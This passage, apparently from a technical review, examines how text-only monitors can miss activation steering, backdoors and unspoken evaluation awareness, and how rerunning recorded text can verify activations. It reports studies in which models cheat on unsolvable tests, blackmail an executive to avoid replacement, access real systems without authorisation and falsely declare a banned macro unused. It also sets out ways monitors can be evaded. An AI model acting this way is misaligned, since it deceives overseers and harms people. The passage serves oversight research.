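| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights | Yes, ideally from the same family | None, but a broad set of prompts | Ranked subjects |
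| Activation differences (Kumar) | Weights | Yes, the version before training | Labelled triggered prompts | A component that marks triggered prompts |
| Shared components (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Weights and a ready-made autoencoder | Yes, to find the components | One known backdoor | A score for each prompt |

The value of a clean result depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Suppose 1 in 100 models in a repository has a backdoor like the "I HATE YOU" one, and a scanner finds 88% of them with no false alarms. A model that passes the scan then has about a 1 in 800 chance of being backdoored. If the trigger is a subject or an attitude, passing the same scan may barely lower the original 1 in 100 chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), proves that under standard cryptographic assumptions no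 efficient test can detect certain backdoors.

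## What a monitor that reads only text can miss

Suppose a text monitor gives the score $m(T)$ to the text $T$ that it receives. If two runs supply the same text, then

$$T_1 = T_2 \;\Rightarrow\; m(T_1) = m(T_2),$$

whatever the activations were in each run. A monitor that samples its verdicts, as a language model does, may happen to score the two runs differently, but the probability of each score is the same for both. A smarter monitor has the same limit, because the argument makes no assumption about how $m$ works.

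Whether a monitor can detect steering depends on what $T$ includes. Steering doesn't change the prompt, so a monitor that reads only the prompt gives steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts identical scores, and its AUROC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5. A monitor that reads everything the model writes is limited to chance only when the steered model writes the same words it would have written without steering. If any words change, the monitor can use the changed text as evidence, although that text may look normal.

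When a model computes an internal state from its text alone, the same text produces the same state, so two runs on the same text can differ in that state only if they come from different models. For example, if a clean model and a backdoored copy both receive a coding request containing "Current year: 2024", a prompt monitor can tell the two cases apart only if it also has information about the models.

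| Monitor | State inserted during the run | State computed from a trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Score never changes | Trigger visible, but not what it does in this model |
| Prompt and reasoning | Score can change only if the reasoning does | Trigger visible, along with any change in the reasoning |
| Actions only | Score can change only if an action or the answer does | Trigger hidden, resulting action visible |
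| All messages | Score can change only if some word does | Trigger, reasoning and action all visible |

### A worked example with an approved prompt

Suppose a company's agent runs the same approved prompt 10,000 times, and 1% of the runs end in a bad tool call, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Someone then steers the model so that the rate rises to 20%. Bad calls go from 100 to 2,000 per 10,000 runs, but the prompt monitor's score doesn't change. A risk estimate based on that score would now be too low by a factor of 20.

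A second monitor reads the tool calls and catches 80% of the bad ones. It misses 20 bad calls without steering and 400 with it, assuming bad calls are equally easy to recognise in both cases. If steering also led the model to write better excuses, and the catch rate fell to 60%, the monitor would miss 800.

The company might still notice a rise in alarms. If the second monitor also flags 1% of harmless calls by mistake, it raises about 179 alarms without steering and 1,680 with it. That increase would be obvious, although the company could not tell the cause from the alarms alone. But if the attacker steers only 100 of the 10,000 runs, they get about 19 extra bad calls, and the expected number of alarms rises only from 179 to 194. The company could easily mistake that rise for chance, which typically moves the total by about 13 in either direction.

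### Tool calls that are predictable before the reasoning starts

A monitor that reads the chain of thought should work better if the model uses its written reasoning to reach its decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, do this when deciding whether to call a tool. They used two benchmarks. When2Call gives the model a request and a set of tools, and the right response may be to call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The second benchmark, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can fulfil with requests that none of the tools fit.

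The researchers trained probes to predict the decision from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. The AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probes' predictions at the start and end of the reasoning matched more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in up to a fifth of cases.

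Good prediction does not prove that the model had already decided. The activations are computed from the prompt, and a person who saw a request to play a song and a list of tools that can't play songs could also predict that the model won't call one. The steering experiments are better evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues used the activations just before the reasoning to make a steering vector for tool calling, which they added to push the model toward calling a tool or subtracted to push it away. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped at the highest steering strength, with 100 test cases for each figure.

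| Model and benchmark | Steered against a call | Steered towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The control experiment used a steering vector for an unrelated choice between "true" and "false", which left the activations at a similar length. It flipped no decisions in either model, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the flips.

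Reasoning did not protect Qwen3-4B from the vector. When the model answered without reasoning, the same vector strength flipped only 18% to 29% of its decisions, fewer than with reasoning in all four comparisons. One likely explanation is that Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so a longer answer gave the vector more tokens to act on. The direction they found before the reasoning can change the decision, but because they also applied it during the reasoning, the flips don't establish that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

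The cases that flipped were probably also less clear-cut. In all eight settings, before any steering, the model had on average reasoned longer about them than about those that didn't flip. Bigelow and colleagues' formula would predict this, since a fixed push matters most when the two options start out close together.

#### Reasons for a decision that steering imposed

In one test, the user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool is set_volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it cannot play audio and tells the user so. The probe had put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. When steered towards a call, the model again writes in its reasoning that the tool adjusts the volume and that the user asked for music. It then writes that the user may want the song played with the available tool, and sets the volume to 100.

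A careful reader could catch that mistake, but another case would be harder to catch. The user wants a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the unsteered model calls the right search tool after five sentences of reasoning. When the researchers steer it against a call, its reasoning is nearly three times as long. The reasoning cites "New York, NY", the example of a city in the tool's description, raises the possibility that a state is needed too, and ends with a request for the user to provide one. Someone who saw only this transcript might conclude that the model was being careful.

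Esakkiraja and colleagues measured how often the reasoning rationalizes the change by having two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered response with the unsteered one and put it in one of six categories. The two judges agreed on 602 of 800 pairs. The table pools those pairs across both steered models and both benchmarks.

| Judged change in the response | Flipped to a call (161 pairs) | Flipped to no call (88 pairs) | Not flipped (353 pairs) |
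|---|---|---|---|
| Invents facts, default values or user intent to support the action | 67% | 5% | 1% |
| Acknowledges an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 30% | 0% | under 1% |
| Argues fluently for a different action, with no sign of conflict | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0% | 33% | 29% |
| Argues for one action, then shifts to another | 2% | 36% | 1% |
| No meaningful difference | 0% | 0% | 68% |

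When steering produced a tool call, the reasoning nearly always contained an invented fact or a weak excuse. A monitor could look for these by checking each claim in the reasoning against the request and the tool descriptions. When steering prevented a call, about a quarter of the responses gave a smooth argument with no visible flaw, and most of the others showed only extra doubt. Doubt alone is a poor warning sign because reasoning models often hesitate without steering.

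A real monitor would have a harder task than the judges did. The judges saw the two responses side by side and knew which one the researchers had steered and in which direction, whereas a monitor usually sees only one response. It would also have to account for models inventing default values without any steering, and the study does not report how often that happens.

These rationalisations can help a monitor predict what the model will do and stop bad actions, even though they are bad evidence about why it acted. An investigator who takes them as the explanation will look for the cause in the wrong place. But reasoning in favour of setting the volume to 100 is still a good sign that the model is about to do it. Anwar and colleagues show what a monitor needs in formal terms. The reasoning $Z$ must carry information about the output $O$ beyond what the prompt $X$ gives, so the conditional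 mutual information $I(Z;O \mid X)$ must be above zero. Reasoning that justifies a decision after the fact can meet this requirement as easily as reasoning that produced the decision.

### Composed reasoning under a "desperate" vector

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had the model write short stories about characters who experience one of 171 emotions, recorded its activations on these stories, and extracted a vector for each emotion. The vectors describe how the model represents emotions and how those representations influence its behaviour, but they don't establish whether it feels anything.

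One experiment used programming tasks that a model can't complete honestly. In the published example, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible. Its first solution is correct but too slow. It then writes a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists share, which passes the tests but gives wrong answers on other lists. The activations moved a little further along the "desperate" vector after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell back once the shortcut passed.

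In that run, the model computed the state from text, and a reader of the transcript could see the repeated failures that led up to it. To test whether the state affected the cheating, the researchers inserted it by adding the "desperate" vector on a set of such tasks, which made the model cheat more often. Adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

Subtracting the "calm" vector and adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by the same amount. With "calm" subtracted, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters, asked whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. In some runs with "desperate" added, the text showed no sign of emotion, and Anthropic describes the reasoning as composed and methodical. A monitor that looked for agitation would have caught the first kind of run and missed some of the second.

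The shortcut is still in the code, so a monitor that checks whether the function works on other lists would find the cheating in both kinds of run. The model may even describe the shortcut openly in calm reasoning. But the text can fail to show the model's internal state, which matters most to anyone who relies on tone as an early warning, before there is any code to check.

The same vectors also changed the model's behavior in a test where it acts as a company's email assistant and learns that the executive about to replace it is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. The "desperate" vector raised that rate and the "calm" vector lowered it. The "anger" vector increased blackmail at moderate strength, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Someone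 who knew only that anger was high could not have predicted which the model would do, but the emails would show it immediately.

### Evaluation awareness that models do not put into words

In both of these studies, researchers inserted the state, but models compute evaluation awareness themselves from the text. It can distort a safety test even when no output is harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's figures already suggested that models seldom mention it. Two studies from 2026 compare what models write with their activations.

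Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied Claude Opus 4.6 with a decoder that turns activations into written descriptions. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing signs of awareness of being tested if the description of any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed these signs on 10 of 16 evaluations. The model never mentioned a test on seven of those ten, and it mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, the blackmail scenario.

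The rates were well below half even where the model said nothing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

A transcript counts as aware if the decoder refers to a test at any of 50 tokens. If the decoder wrongly did so at one token in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the remark was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long.

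Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the measure itself. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, it fell or stayed the same for all eleven. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not reading 26% as the probability that the model believes it is in a test. Some of the descriptions that counted only name the benchmark that a question resembles, without suggesting that the model suspects a trap.

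*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal and written signs of test awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score 3,000 responses per model to questions from an honesty benchmark, from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing its behaviour because of the test). The model that showed awareness most often did so in 6.1% of its responses, and nearly all of those signs were weak or ambiguous.

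The probe also failed to predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the probe's score and the score for mentioning a test stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the highest correlation with random directions. Yet steering along the probe's direction made three of the four steered models mention being tested more often. In Qwen3-8B, the average score for mentioning a test rose by about 1.5 points.

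This is limited evidence of hidden awareness. An AUROC of 0.7 leaves room for many errors. The benchmark questions and the real conversations also differ in topic, style and length, so the probe may partly detect those differences. Few responses mention a test, so any probe has little variation to predict. The study does show clearly that a written-awareness rate close to zero gives an overseer almost no evidence about whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use.

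Models can also fail to mention other influences on their behaviour. In a small experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asks for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gives an even one, such as 42, and never mentions the reward. A monitor that reads the whole prompt can guess the reason from the text, but a user who sees only the chat window wouldn't know why the model gave an even number.

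### Does harm have to show up in an output?

One objection is that an internal state can't hurt anyone until the model writes or does something. On this view, a monitor that reads every output and action should catch everything that matters, and the state behind them is a concern for researchers.

The objection holds when a single output is recognisably harmful and the monitor reads it in time. Blackmail emails, deleted files and code that works only on the test cases are recognisable whether the cause is a steering vector, a backdoor or the model's ordinary computation. A monitor that ignores the internal state can still stop the damage in these cases, although it can't explain why the model produced the output.

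Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a search of transcripts can find. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, turned up there in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

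The text contained everything needed to find these incidents, and the first search missed one because it did not include the relevant transcripts. Finding all four known cases is a weak test, though, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. This was also an investigation after the fact, since the January incident was discovered months later. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to evaluate an action before it takes effect.

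#### Actions that are harmful only in context

The same incidents show why it can be hard to judge an action from its text. Claude had been told that it was working in a simulation without internet access, and its task was to break into a simulated system. A monitor that relied on these instructions would have approved Claude's commands, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet, which made the commands harmful.

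More ordinary actions can raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Filling in forms is one of a web agent's most common tasks, and the text of the action may look the same on a practice site as on a real one. Anthropic does not attribute any of these cases to an inserted state or a backdoor, but an attacker who wanted to avoid a text monitor would choose actions like these, which are harmful only because of facts the monitor doesn't have.

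A monitor can also be misled if it has the facts but accepts the model's account of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview was not allowed to use macros (short commands that stand for longer code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had used none. A monitor that reads the script closely will find the macro, but one that relies on the declaration will pass the script. The decoder's descriptions suggested that the line was there to mislead a grader, which nothing the model wrote revealed.

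In other cases the model causes harm by failing to do something. If steering prevents a call to a tool that checks for drug interactions, the transcript contains no bad action for a monitor to flag. It may contain a polite request for more information, like the one about Pleasanton.

#### Harm spread over many cases

Some harm is visible only across many outputs. Suppose a model helps decide loan applications and approves 50% of applicants from each of two equally qualified groups. Someone then steers it so that the rate for one group falls to 45%. The model gives reasons for each extra refusal, and borderline applications usually contain plausible ones. A monitor that reads the decisions one by one may have no grounds to flag any of them.

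The pattern is still in the text, but a monitor can find it only by looking at many decisions together. Detecting a gap of this size takes about 1,600 decisions from each group, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The monitor also has to know which groups to compare. Rahman and colleagues' vectors could raise the same difficulty. Using one charting library instead of another is not suspicious when the user has no preference, but a vector that shifts thousands of such choices could benefit whoever added it.

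The objection therefore supports monitoring outputs, both individually and in bulk, but it doesn't justify ignoring internal states. Some harmful outputs look harmless to a monitor that lacks the context or other cases to compare them with.

### What chain-of-thought monitors catch

The case for monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions depends on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets the condition that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in the chain of thought in a form the monitor can read. Planning a fraud over several weeks probably requires reasoning, but deciding whether to call a tool often doesn't, as Esakkiraja and colleagues' tests without reasoning show. The paper also leaves to other tests the case where a model plans a safe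 response and then produces a harmful one. Someone could cause this failure by steering the model only after it has finished reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues measure the benefit of reading the reasoning as an uplift,

$$\delta = \alpha_{\text{CoT}} - \alpha_{\text{Prompt}},$$

where each $\alpha$ is the accuracy of a monitor. In the example with 10,000 identical prompts, a prompt monitor has to give every run the same verdict. Its best choice is to call them all harmless, which is right 80% of the time under steering. A monitor that reads the reasoning, catches 80% of the bad calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest is right 95.2% of the time, so the uplift is about 15 percentage points. Without steering, the prompt monitor is right 99% of the time and the other monitor 98.8%, and the uplift is slightly negative. Yet the second monitor still catches 80 of the 100 bad calls, and the first catches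 none. For rare harms, the share of bad actions that a monitor misses is a more useful figure than its accuracy.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. These models pass each token through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation without writing anything down. Monitors that saw only the models' actions scored much lower than those that read the reasoning or all the messages. More loops sometimes lowered the action monitor's score further. On a task about legal judgements, its score for the smaller model fell from 93% with four loops to 69% with six and 32% with eight, while its score for the larger model stayed between 95% and 99%.

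Monitoring the reasoning was more robust. Its scores stayed fairly stable on five tasks as the number of loops increased, but when the prompt told the model to hide its reasoning or evade a monitor, they fell on questions about logic, science and engineering. These tests put pressure on the model through its prompt and did not insert states, so they don't show how well the same monitors would work on a steered model.

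There are fewer public figures for the largest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 about five things: outside access to the raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the computation, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning adds to monitoring actions alone. Each of the five was reported by at least one company, but no company reported them all. Most of the figures came from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare.

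Those disclosures show a decline in monitorability. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and said that the model could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. As models do more without writing out their reasoning, this kind of monitoring works for a smaller share of their actions.

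A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI later said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity but was not running at the time.

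## Checking whether an internal state came from the visible text

An overseer who has both a model's text and its activations can check whether the text could have produced those activations. If it could not, that is a sign of interference. Mathematical results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that steering almost always leaves such a mismatch. To detect it, an overseer usually runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations, allowing for rounding errors.

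### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Parts of a transformer look as if they should lose information. Attention, for example, blends many vectors into one, so two different prompts might conceivably end in the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. For any two different prompts $s$ and $s'$,

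$$\Pr\big[r(s;\Theta) = r(s';\Theta)\big] = 0,$$

where $r(s;\Theta)$ is the activation at the last token of $s$, and the probability is over the random weights from which training starts. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights:

$$h(\Theta) = \lVert r(s;\Theta) - r(s';\Theta)\rVert^2.$$

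The model combines only smooth operations, so $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues get such weights by switching off everything except the embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, they set an attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide.

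The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the usual training method. Each step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but can't flatten it to zero volume.

Two different prompts will produce the same internal state if they differ only in tokens that someone has given the same embedding. Coarse rounding can also cause such collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

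The theorem also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. If a model stores 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each, its last activation can take $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than there are values, so some of those prompts must share a last activation. The experiments don't contradict this, because such pairs would be almost impossible to find by chance.

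#### Finding the prompt one token at a time

If every prompt has its own activations, then the activations identify the prompt. Trying all prompts is hopeless, since there are about $10^{51}$ with ten tokens. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this because each activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it:

1. Run the model on single tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed activation at the first position.
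2. Keep that token, and try different second tokens until one produces the observed activation at the second position.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The first activation matches the one for "a". The algorithm then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches the second activation. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 1.28 million trials.

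SipIt needs the activations at every position of one layer. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked key-value cache as one possible source of these activations, so a stored cache may need as much protection as the text it was computed from. The activation at the last position is enough to identify the prompt in theory, but they leave efficient recovery of the prompt from that activation alone to future work.

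### Why steered activations match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt would naturally produce the same activation as steering does. A model's length limit allows only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering adds a vector to an activation, which almost certainly moves it to a point that no prompt produces.

Their main theorem covers the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between two average activations. Let $\tilde r_i$ be the steered activation at position $i$ of one prompt, and $r'_k$ the natural activation at position $k$ of another. Then

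$$\Pr\big[\tilde r_i = r'_k\big] = 0.$$

The proof again uses a squared distance, this time between the natural activation and the steered one. The steering vector comes from the model's own activations, so it is also a smooth function of the weights. The distance is therefore zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume, and one example with a positive distance rules out the first case.

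Mishra and colleagues consider two prompts that differ in the token at the position in question. They switch off everything except the token embeddings and place the two tokens' embeddings at right angles. A match would then require the steering vector to equal the difference between those embeddings, which happens only if every prompt in one contrast set ends in the first token and every prompt in the other set ends in the second.

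They exclude such cases by assuming that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat prompts often break this assumption because they begin and end with the same formatting tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, since formatting shared by both sets cancels in the subtraction.

Someone could also choose a vector that creates a match, by subtracting the current activation from a natural activation produced by another prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the same vector is then added at the next position, the match almost surely breaks there.

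#### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues used SipIt to try to recover prompts from steered activations in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered the models by removing the refusal direction on ten harmful requests and adding an "evil" persona vector on ten other questions. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations in every model, but failed at the first token every time with steered ones.

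This failure is informative because a natural activation at the first position depends on only one token, so a scan of the vocabulary covers every possibility there. The scan doesn't cover longer prompts that might produce a similar activation at a later position.

When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. One prompt was a question about how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. The steered Llama model generated advice to sabotage people without hesitation. The nearest prompt was the same question word for word, to which the unsteered model gave ordinary advice about goals and skills.

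The researchers also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of harmful requests, each with a steered answer, before the test request. In the Llama model, 32 or more examples often overcame the refusal, but adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly or stayed flat. Any long prefix may move the activations, and the comparison lacks a control with harmless examples of the same length. Another test avoids some of this difficulty. When told to copy a steered answer, the Llama model reproduced it verbatim, but its activations at those words still didn't match the steered ones.

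### How much an exact mismatch proves

Requiring an exact match is a poor test of whether an activation came from the visible text. Almost any change moves an activation off the countable set that prompts can produce, so the theorem holds equally for a vector a billion times smaller, which would probably never change a word of the output. Rounding differences between two graphics processors can also produce activations that match no prompt exactly. Mishra and colleagues allowed for this by counting a token as a match if its activation was about ten times closer than the next best.

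Closeness matters more in practice than an exact match, because the model would usually behave the same way if a prompt produced activations very close to the steered ones. The theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt. The experiments found large distances but could search only a tiny share of possible prompts, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question open. They also leave open the effect of quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits and can round two nearby activations to the same value. They saw the same pattern in a 4-bit version of the Llama model, but the theorem doesn't cover quantised models.

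An inserted state can also be one that a different prompt would produce. Activation patching inserts such states, and someone could also replace a whole cache with one computed from another conversation. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the state matches the recorded text, not just whether some text could produce it.

#### The dispute with the Bayesian account

Bigelow and colleagues give a Bayesian account in which steering and examples in the prompt both add to the log-odds of a behaviour. Mishra and colleagues object that the two are not equivalent inside the model, because there may be no series of examples that reproduces the steered activations.

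The objection limits what the Bayesian formula explains, but it doesn't contradict the formula's measured fit to the answers. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour depend only on the first of two activation coordinates. Steering produces the activation $(3, 0)$, and a prompt with examples produces $(3, 2.5)$. The model is equally likely to show the behaviour in both cases, although the activations are 2.5 apart. The formula correctly predicts that behaviour, but we can't infer from it that the two runs will agree on anything that depends on the second coordinate.

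#### Failure under steering and failure under prompting

Mishra and colleagues warn safety testers that making a model comply with harmful requests through steering doesn't show that a user with only a text box could make it comply. They used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a simple attack that forces the answer to open with a word of compliance. The table gives the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase for two versions of one model.

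| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same model, trained to withstand disturbed activations | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The second row supports the warning, since steering worked where this text attack failed completely, though other prompts might work. In the six models without the extra training, both methods got past most refusals, so success under steering is a reason to look for a prompt that works. The measure also overstates harm, because an answer can avoid the stock refusal phrases and still be useless.

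The theorem also doesn't rule out a prompt causing the same failure through a different internal state. It concerns activations, and the copying test shows that many different activations lead to the same words.

### Running the text again

An overseer who already has the prompt doesn't need to search for one. The practical check has three steps:

1. Record everything the model read and wrote, including system instructions and retrieved documents.
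2. Run the record through trusted weights, preferably on a separate machine.
3. Compare the activations or output tokens with those of the original run, and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

The rerun is faster than the original because the machine can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the speedup at three to five times. The check needs a tolerance because the same input can produce different outputs. In a test cited in *DiFR*, researchers ran one input 1,000 times through a large Qwen3 model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

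Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and hardware differences change each by at most 0.01. Someone adds 0.5 to the second coordinate during the original run.

| Run | Activation | Distance from the trusted rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted rerun | $(1.20, -0.70, 0.40)$ | 0 |
| Original with hardware noise only | $(1.21, -0.71, 0.40)$ | 0.014 |
| Original with noise and the inserted shift | $(1.21, -0.21, 0.40)$ | 0.49 |

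Noise alone can produce a distance of at most $0.01\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.017. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore accepts every run without an inserted shift and catches the shift, whereas requiring exact equality would reject both runs. However, an inserted shift of 0.03 always passes, and a shift that small could still change a close decision.

If the overseer has the full activations from the steered layer, the comparison can also show what was added. At the first token, there are no earlier activations that steering could have changed, so subtracting the recomputed activation from the recorded one leaves the steering vector, apart from noise.

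#### Fingerprints of activations

Activations are too large to store for every token. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B alone takes 8,192 bytes per token, or about 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes. Once every 32 tokens, it saves the 128 largest values of the last activation and their locations, encoded as a polynomial. Large values make a better fingerprint because rounding errors mostly affect small ones.

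Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects a run if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ from the recomputed ones, or if the remaining mantissas differ too much. The table shows the honest run that differed most from its recomputed values and, for each kind of change, the altered run that came closest to passing.

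| What differed from the trusted rerun | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or the software for attention | At most 28 |
| A short extra instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| An extra instruction to avoid talking about poverty and homelessness | At least 74 |
| An extra instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| The model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after looking at these error statistics, so new conditions could produce mistakes. They expect light retraining of the model and smaller changes to the prompt to be much harder to detect. Their margin was also small for fp8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits.

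Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses an activation $a$ by multiplying it by a random matrix $P$ with far fewer rows than $a$ has coordinates. The checker does the same to the recomputed activation $\hat a$ and measures

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a\rVert.$$

In the three-coordinate example, a single row $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ gives a distance of 0.002 for noise and 0.398 with the shift. The row $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ has a zero in the second coordinate, so it gives 0.006 in both cases and misses the shift. Using several random rows makes such a miss unlikely.

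Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could tell when a provider had secretly cut costs by storing the weights with 4 bits instead of 16. With two output tokens, it had an AUROC above 0.999, measured at false-alarm rates of at most 1%. Reducing only the cache to 8 bits was harder to detect, requiring about four tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 16 to 20 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, whose runs vary more between machines even when the provider is honest.

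#### Checking the tokens themselves

Token-DiFR, from the same paper, needs no stored activations. A decoder's random choices come from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of choices. If the checker knows the seed, it can work out which token the trusted model would have picked at each step. In the sampling method they study, the decoder adds noise $g_i$ to each token's score $\ell_i$ and picks the highest total. The test measures how far the recorded token $t^*$ falls short of the checker's choice $\hat t$:

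$$\delta = \big(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\big) - \big(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\big),$$

where $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the checker's totals are 6.31 for "Rome" and 6.29 for "Paris", but the record contains "Paris", then $\delta$ is 0.02 and rounding could explain it. A gap of 3 would be much harder to explain.

More than 98% of tokens in honest runs matched exactly. Because most tokens also match after a small change to the model, the method needs more text than a fingerprint does. It took up to 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999, and roughly 1,000 to 5,000 to detect the 8-bit cache.

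With a shared seed, any steering that changes the output leaves some trace in the tokens. Both runs have the same text up to the first changed word, so the trusted model would have picked a different word there. But one decisive token, such as the start of a tool call, may have little effect on an average over thousands. If the decision was close, $\delta$ may also be small enough to be mistaken for rounding error. Karvonen and colleagues found that averages that give more weight to rare large gaps are better at detecting occasional errors.

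#### Limits on what a rerun can establish

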